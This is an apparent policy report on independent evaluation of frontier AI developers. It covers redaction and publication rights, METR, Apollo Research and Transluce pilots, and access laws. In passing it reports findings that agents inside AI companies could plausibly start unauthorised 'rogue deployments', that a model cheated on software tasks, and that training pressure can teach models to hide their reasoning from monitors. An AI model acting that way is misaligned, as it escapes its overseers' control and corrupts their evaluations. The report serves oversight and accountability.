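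Embedded evaluators' technical independence could weaken over time because AI developers want their help fixing problems. An evaluator who designs a repair will later have to judge whether it works. Goodfire is the most exposed to this conflict because its job includes improving OpenAI's models. An organisation could avoid the conflict by sending different people to check the repair.

Even inspectors with legal powers accept limits. Bank inspectors from the European Central Bank work to a predefined scope and have read-only access to the bank's systems. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency may visit only agreed points in a nuclear facility, and the state can send its own representatives to accompany them. OpenAI's use of a fixed scope is not unusual, but it has a weakness: OpenAI can refuse to widen the scope, and no one outside the company has the power to overrule that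 refusal if an evaluator disagrees.

An embedded evaluator, like an independent verification and validation (IV&V) team that works close to the programmers, can report findings to the developer quickly. The evaluator can show an engineer a fault and see it fixed before the model is finished. At OpenAI, this will work only if the evaluator is allowed to talk to that engineer.

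## Who decides what the verifier may publish

Evaluators who work inside an AI company learn things they have promised to keep secret, so their agreement with the company must specify who decides what goes into the public report. The company may hold any of four powers over that report.

| Power | What the developer can do | Good reason for it | How it can mislead readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Stop the report from appearing | A leak of a valuable secret cannot be undone | Readers see only the reports that the developer accepted |
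| Redaction | Remove particular non-public information | Rivals or attackers could use some details | Readers get a conclusion without the evidence for it |
| Delay | Hold the report back for a time | The developer can fix a flaw before attackers read about it | The report appears after the decision it might have changed |
| Silent exit | Leave before publication without anyone announcing it | Hesitant companies are more willing to take part | Readers do not learn who left, or why |

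A delay in publication with no end date works like a veto. The British government, for example, stopped publishing reports on Huawei's evaluation centre after 2021, although work there continued.

Letting a developer redact facts is different from letting it alter conclusions. Suppose an evaluator writes that a developer's monitoring system missed 30 of 100 planted attacks and is therefore inadequate. If the developer may only redact facts, it can remove the two numbers, and readers will still see the evaluator's conclusion but can't check it. A developer that may also alter conclusions can remove the word "inadequate" and so mislead readers about what the evaluator thinks.

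Contracts do not always make clear what the company may redact. METR's latest agreement with Anthropic let the company redact any non-public information. Read literally, that could include METR's verdict on a secret system, because the verdict is not public until METR publishes it.

Removing figures can also leave a statement that is true but misleading. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. The private version added that the real figure could plausibly be above two, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested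 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

### METR's agreements up to October 2026

In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to review a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the main conclusion and disagreed with some of the reasoning. Because of a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, but made no changes. METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check the text for confidential information and not judge METR's conclusions. Anthropic kept to this understanding, but METR would have had little recourse if it hadn't.

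Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in Anthropic's own report. METR considered their scope, the reasons Anthropic gave for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any affected METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were fairly small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. METR thought they were reasonable.

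Two of them did matter to METR's assessment. One hid an estimate of how much more effective computing power (adjusted for better algorithms) Anthropic had used to train Opus 4. The other hid details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, the final report stated that Anthropic had shown METR this information. METR could not directly verify the estimate, so readers had to trust Anthropic as well as METR.

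An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three and nine. Anthropic had addressed some of the issues between the two versions, which is a normal benefit of showing the company a draft. METR reported both sets of figures, so readers could see that the original report had been weaker.

In early 2026 METR tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, along with private information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then published a single report, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which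 agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could make such deployments hard to shut down.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But a company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. The companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves. METR mentioned this only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions, so the report omitted some interesting supporting details without a note.

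METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It objected to relatively few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful writer might leave out such claims anyway, but METR does not say that it held flattering claims to the same standard. One reader commented that METR needs the companies more than they need METR.

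Two other publications that spring and summer show that developers have allowed criticism to be published. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, and METR thought the survey's sample size and framing made the results weak evidence. In June, METR (2026) published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve. They showed that the model had cheated on software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. However, a few published criticisms cannot show how often developers veto reports, because vetoed reports are not published.

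METR published a statement of its approach to risk assessment on 14 October. It has since cited the statement in support of a right to disclose whether a developer made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which appeared six days later, still followed older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report.

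### The November assessment

METR's next publication drew on much deeper access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

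METR published its results on 5 November, a week after the work ended. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and that its chief executive had called for slower progress in AI while METR was at work. The power to delay the report by even a month would have been valuable to the company.

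METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

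Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ..." This is plausible, because METR had seen figures on how Anthropic trains its models and divides its computing power, and forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, particularly regrets the loss of METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether AI R&D will keep accelerating.

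METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. METR says the table and notes in the text cover every redaction important to its conclusions.

Mowshowitz thinks METR implies that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also warns that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore cannot interpret the hidden evidence differently or check METR's work.

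The redactions did not prevent METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic removed nothing from the October review and a great deal from the November assessment, even though it had more formal power over the review, which it could have vetoed. The likely reason is that METR had much more to reveal in November. A right to redact becomes more important as evaluators see more, even if the developer has given up its veto.

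### Meta-transparency in OpenAI's pilots

Meta-transparency is the verifier's right to state publicly what it could not see or was not allowed to say. Apollo Research called OpenAI's agreement to this an essential part of its four-month pilot. The right discourages redaction because a developer that removes a damaging fact knows the verifier may report that something important is missing.

The table compares three sets of publication terms. The terms for Apollo Research come from its own announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes.

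| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer may ask for or do | Redact any non-public information | Request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended significantly on them | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
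| Special restriction | None announced | OpenAI must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo Research can establish it independently | No published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo Research has the clearest protection for its conclusions, because its terms bar OpenAI from removing a finding for being unfavourable, the motive readers would worry about most. The protection is incomplete, since OpenAI could cite confidentiality as its reason for removing such a finding, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether that was the real reason. But Apollo Research could explain how the removal affected its conclusions.

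The restriction on Transluce goes beyond redacting facts. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its public report can cover only released models. If the internal model turned out to be the more deceptive one, Transluce could not publish that result. This is a serious limit because embedded evaluators are supposed to examine internal use. METR's report on four companies included conclusions about internal models, which suggests that a general ban is unnecessary. OpenAI could protect an unannounced product by delaying the results until the product is released.

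Transluce has editorial control of its report, though OpenAI may "request" redactions. If the two disagree about redactions or access, Transluce can take the dispute to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which is independent of the company's managers but still part of OpenAI's structure. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings, including those on the internal model. Transluce will describe its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make them easier to compare with other evaluators' terms.

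OpenAI's rules for the pilots also provide for delays, called "responsible disclosure periods". Security researchers use this term for the time a company gets to fix a flaw before they publish it. A delay makes sense when the finding is a way around a safeguard, but less sense when the finding is that staff ignored a warning, because publishing that would not help an attacker.

Meta-transparency has already had some effect. Less than three weeks after the pilot was announced, Apollo Research told the public that OpenAI had narrowed its work. But the right depends on the evaluator's judgement of what is important, and an evaluator that wants another invitation may decide that a missing detail isn't worth mentioning. The right also doesn't cover facts the evaluator never learned.

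### Employees who talk to evaluators

Much of what an evaluator learns comes from the company's staff. In METR's 2025 review, for example, Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on its models' reasoning traces, meaning that training had hardly rewarded or penalised what the models wrote there. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its real reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

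METR had also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's written answers. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check on a large company, but private contact at least lets employees contradict their managers.

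On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The dismissals raised doubts about how freely employees can talk. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

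The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts may be partly compatible. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something the company has forbidden, and a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule more harshly against its critics. Outsiders would need to know what the researchers sent, what their instructions were and how OpenAI treated similar breaches.

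Whichever account is right, employees who see colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute about contact with an evaluator have a reason to say less, particularly if the limits are unclear. The rules for Apollo Research's pilot, which OpenAI announced five weeks later, make the limits clearer but also tighter, because OpenAI must be involved in substantive conversations with staff it has not approved. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but this helps only if the employee has spoken. A written list of subjects that staff may discuss freely, with a promise not to punish honest mistakes, would do more to encourage staff to speak.

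### What readers can infer from hidden evidence

When a developer withholds the evidence behind an evaluator's conclusion, readers have to rely on the evaluator's word. They need to ask how often the evaluator is right, and whether anyone had the power or the motive to change the conclusion.

Suppose that half of all companies have a serious problem, and that an evaluator who sees everything reaches the right verdict 80 per cent of the time. If the evaluator always publishes its honest verdict, it is 80 per cent likely to be right, whether it is good or bad news. Now suppose that, to stay on good terms with companies, the evaluator turns a quarter of its adverse verdicts into reassuring ones. The chance that a reassuring report is right falls to

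$$\frac{0.8+0.2\times 0.25}{(0.8+0.2\times 0.25)+(0.2+0.8\times 0.25)}=\frac{0.85}{1.25}=0.68.$$

An adverse report is still 80 per cent likely to be right. Readers should therefore discount a favourable report from an evaluator under pressure more than an adverse one.

Silent exit, by contrast, distorts the picture of the industry more than the picture of any company that stays. If half the companies have a serious problem, and half of those facing an adverse verdict leave before publication, two thirds of the published reports will be reassuring. Each published report is still as reliable as before, provided the evaluator is honest.

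On this reasoning, METR's suggestion that Anthropic had already crossed its warning threshold deserves considerable weight, because pressure from the company would probably have softened it. It isn't obvious whether Anthropic would have wanted the estimate of a twofold speed-up to be higher or lower, since rapid progress may please investors and alarm regulators.

Readers can also compare the conclusion with the evidence that remains. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is about as wide as the range it got from the public index, so the hidden evidence does not seem to have narrowed the estimate much. The hidden evidence may have made METR more confident that the index reflects real progress. Readers have much less evidence about bottlenecks.

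Even a correct conclusion is less useful if nobody else can study the reasons for it. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgement. An evaluator repeating METR's assessment at a different company can copy the analysis of the index but not the parts METR found most informative. Anthropic has said it wants evaluators to share evidence as well as conclusions, in place of information that Anthropic cannot publish. In November the public got conclusions but only some of the evidence.

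### A second reader, a confidential annex and later release

One partial remedy is to have a second outsider read the full evidence and say whether it supports the conclusion. METR did something similar in 2025 when it read Anthropic's unredacted report and judged the redactions. In the example above, when two honest evaluators who make mistakes independently agree, they are right about 94 per cent of the time. The gain is smaller if both rely on the same records, because both may be missing facts the developer left out. The second reader should be able to ask for new material, and someone other than the developer should choose that reader. Letting one more person read the evidence in the developer's offices adds much less risk than publishing it, though the developer may object that each additional reader could leak its secrets.

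A confidential annex would give a regulator the full evidence while the public received the shorter version. PulseAugur's summary of a METR proposal describes this kind of tiered disclosure, in which some information goes only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR acknowledged that disclosure might reveal competitive information or lead developers to avoid looking for risks. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress use its legal powers to obtain the full November report.

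An annex is most useful when the regulator can act on what it reads. Otherwise the public learns little more than that another body has seen the evidence. The regulator also needs staff who can judge the evidence, and it should be free to say when the public version is misleading. Transluce's complete report to the Safety and Security Committee resembles an annex, but the committee acts for OpenAI, not the public.

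The third remedy is to give redactions an expiry date. Commercial secrets in AI lose value quickly, so a figure that would help a rival in November 2026 may be harmless two years later. If the evaluator published a cryptographic commitment to the full report at the start, readers could later check that nobody had changed the report. Late release cannot help readers decide whether to trust the current model, but it would let them see how well the evaluator had judged the evidence and help them decide how far to trust its next report. Details of how to defeat a safeguard might have to stay secret longer, because the same method could work on newer models.

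A developer can also replace a redacted fact with a less precise version, such as a range or a rounded figure, which often gives readers most of what they need without giving a rival much. In the August risk report, "roughly two" would have done this.

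## Laws and commitments that oblige developers to give access

AI companies can narrow an evaluator's scope and redact the report mainly because they can refuse access entirely. A purchase contract can require access, as when NASA includes access to source code in its terms, but only from a supplier that wants the sale. A voluntary pledge covers any company willing to make one, but a company that breaks it usually risks only its reputation. A statute also covers companies that would rather refuse access, and it lets a government punish them if they do.

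### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives the European Commission the power to examine general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a "systemic risk", such as helping someone make biological weapons, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risks.

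The Commission can require access for an evaluation, through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 92 does not mention activations or fine-tuning, but the phrase seems broad enough to include them. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards, where the two sides can try to agree on a method.

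The Commission can appoint experts to carry out the evaluation. They must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI developers, so an evaluator that depends on developers' fees might not qualify. The experts work for the Commission, and the Act does not require it to publish their findings. The Act also does not give researchers their own right to apply for access, whereas Article 40 of the Digital Services Act does.

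Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone who enforces the Act to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it afterwards. These duties protect the developer but do not stop it from keeping the test questions sent through its interface.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access, ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer. It can also restrict a model or order the developer to withdraw it from the EU market. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they put on the EU market before August 2025.

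### "Appropriate" access in the Code of Practice

The Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta declined.

Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to have independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk before release. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. Evaluators should get adequate access, including, where appropriate, activations, gradients, reasoning traces and a version of the model with few safeguards. The code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most tests. Developers initially decide what is appropriate, and in practice outsiders have had less time. For example, they got only a few days with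 Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after signing the code.

After releasing a model, signatories to the code should also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' questions without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. They normally may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 working days. The code therefore protects evaluators' tests and reports better than the Act does.

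Breaking the code is not an offence in itself. A developer that does so loses an easy way to show compliance, and the Commission can still use its powers under Articles 91 and 92.

### The White House Accord

The main American commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, whose chief executive had supported embedded evaluators in general terms, was not among them.

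The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that problems get fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three and oversees repairs.

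Anthropic describes the Accord's third commitment as a pledge to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". A company can keep the pledge by hiring either, although they do different work. An auditor might confirm from records that the company ran its monitoring system as planned, while an evaluator might attack the system and find that it misses a third of the attacks. Under the Accord, these reviewers assess whether the company's controls work, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe.

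The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed dates with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for its safety controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

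The Accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A developer could therefore keep its commitment by hiring either a firm that helped design the controls under review or an unconnected firm with a wide remit. The criticism is correct, although Desai's company sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may perform them.

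Evaluators had already proposed rules that would fill this gap. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, appeared 11 days before the Accord. Under its conditions, AI companies would not own or govern the evaluators they host, the two would have no other significant business together, and no payment would depend on the findings. Evaluators would keep full editorial control and disclose what access they had. Accenture would probably fail the condition on other business at Anthropic, since Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code.

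The Accord creates no legal requirements, and its text doesn't say what happens to a company that breaks it. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start" in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026).

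### Testing by the American government

The US government's testers also depend on developers' consent. CAISI, the AI testing centre in the Commerce Department, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. Anthropic later supplied versions of its models that had no safeguards under such an arrangement.

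In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order is aimed at the models most capable of cyberattacks, and it gives the government no authority to approve or block a release (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). A developer could therefore decline the review or release the model despite a bad result.

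Government testers have an advantage over private evaluators because they can use classified knowledge of weapons. They also work for an administration that would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to the vice president's remarks reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. California and New York have similar AI safety laws, but those require developers only to describe how they use outside assessors.

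The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each year, these companies must hire a third party to check whether they have complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, which are published documents that explain how a developer manages catastrophic risks.

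Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's requirements for auditors of frontier AI developers. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may pay for the audit but may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors often lack the technical expertise and AI safety groups often lack experience with formal audits.

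The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, impose confidentiality terms, and require the auditor to read the material on its premises. Those restrictions could be tighter than the Northern California court's, which allow some printouts. An auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to compare hundreds of pages of test records.

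The law also leaves unclear whether the auditor is entitled to access the model, since "reasonably necessary" might support either answer. A developer could argue that records are enough to check compliance, which is the auditor's task. The auditor could reply that nobody can judge whether the developer properly assessed a dangerous ability without repeating some of the tests.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may make any redactions it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify each one as far as those concerns allow. It sends the same redacted copy to the state. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the full report. The developer must keep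 the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the Attorney General could try to obtain it in a lawsuit.

The regulator may know no more than the public, which is a serious weakness. A developer that unnecessarily removed the auditor's most worrying evidence would be breaking the law, but the state would have to detect this from the redacted report. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, which may help an official spot a gap. Sending the full report to the Attorney General in confidence would be a simple improvement.

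The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version of the bill from May, also leaves a gap in its protection for employees. It protects safety staff who report a violation or a serious danger to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who report to the auditor. An employee who worries about losing their job might therefore be safer reporting to the Attorney General than answering the auditor's questions frankly.

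Illinois fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can sue. The European maximum is 3 per cent of revenue, which would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion, or 200 times the larger Illinois fine. A large developer could treat an Illinois fine as a minor expense, though it would find a public lawsuit over a missing audit harder to ignore.

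### Proposals in Congress

Congress has passed no law on access to AI models. Transformer, an AI policy publication, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on access, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others, and let the government require limits on how fast AI abilities grow. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER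 Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would leave audits to private organisations that the federal government licenses and oversees. DLA Piper adds that Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system. Licensing would address Desai's complaint about unqualified auditors, but if developers could still choose among the licensed firms, the firms would have some reason to be lenient. Government evaluators would not depend on developers for their jobs, though they might face pressure from an administration that favours the company.

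The table leaves out these proposals and compares the arrangements already in place.

| Arrangement | Who examines | What they may see | Protection for secrets | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office or experts it appoints | Documents, and the model through an interface or source code | Confidentiality duty on those who enforce the Act | A fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover; possible removal from the market |
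| EU code of practice | Independent evaluators, normally chosen by the developer | Whatever access is adequate, including internals where appropriate | The developer's security terms; a ban on training on evaluators' tests | Harder to show compliance with the Act |
| White House Accord | An auditor or evaluator chosen by the developer | Left to the parties | Left to the parties | No legal penalty |
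| CAISI agreements and June order | Government testers | Models before release, sometimes without safeguards | Negotiated terms | No power to block the release |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor hired by the developer | Materials reasonably necessary to check compliance | Reading on site, limits on notes, redactions | A fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

### The case for compulsion

Supporters of legal requirements argue that voluntary pledges do not bind companies that decline to sign and leave the companies that do sign to bear the burden of openness alone. A statute would impose that burden on every developer it covers.

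The second argument is that an evaluator with a legal right to return next year could write more bluntly. METR admitted that its need for good relations with developers affected its report on four of them. The benefit depends on who chooses the evaluator. Illinois makes the audit compulsory but lets the developer pick the auditor, who may still hope to be hired again next year. The European Commission can appoint its own experts, who are much more independent of the company they examine.

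Self-policing also has a credibility problem. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether even Anthropic's approach, the most open so far, will produce meaningful oversight.

A legal right does not guarantee access, as researchers' long wait for data under the Digital Services Act shows. A right to evaluate models will be of little use if the regulator lacks the staff to exercise it.

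### The case for voluntary terms and the fear of a low minimum

The best argument for voluntary terms is speed. METR had employee-like access at Anthropic within weeks of the company's September pledge, whereas the Illinois law gives developers about 18 months from its signing to the first audit duty. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months, a model that took $4\times10^{26}$ operations in mid-2026 will take fewer than $10^{26}$ by the time that duty begins, so a new model with the same performance could fall below the law's threshold. A voluntary pledge has a computing threshold only if the company includes one.

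Voluntary terms also suit a field that is still working out its methods. Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators quite different access, and others can learn from the results. Staff may also speak more freely to evaluators their company has invited. A company that faces fines for misleading answers will probably route each question through its lawyers, which would make it harder to have the conversations that made METR's work at Anthropic useful.

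Some advocates of deeper access fear that a legal minimum would become the maximum. Once a law sets how much access is enough, a company can refuse any further request on the grounds that it already complies. Its lawyers may add that every extra document increases the risk of a lawsuit. An Illinois developer could reasonably argue that it had met its duty by letting its auditor read records in a reading room without taking notes, which is far less access than METR already has at Anthropic.

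The Illinois law makes the problem worse in one respect, because it punishes a developer for breaking its own safety framework. Since a company can be fined for failing to give the access it promised, but not for promising little, careful lawyers will prefer vague promises. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI supports the nearly identical state laws as the basis for a national standard. If Congress copied only what the three states' laws have in common, it would leave out the audit.

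But voluntary minimums can also become maximums. OpenAI measured its November pilots against the Accord, and without a statute nobody could enforce Altman's stronger promise. The fear that a law would set a low minimum is therefore a better argument for drafting it carefully than for having no law.

A law could set a standard that rises as methods improve, as the European code tries to do with "appropriate" access. It could also require every developer to publish what access its evaluators requested and which requests it refused, so that a company offering more than the minimum gets credit.

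Legal requirements can also be combined with voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed the body and suggested modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public must by law belong to it, and a government agency supervises it. An AI version would need both compulsory membership and government supervision to be more than another pledge. Specialists could then update the tests quickly, and a developer that disliked the terms could not simply leave.
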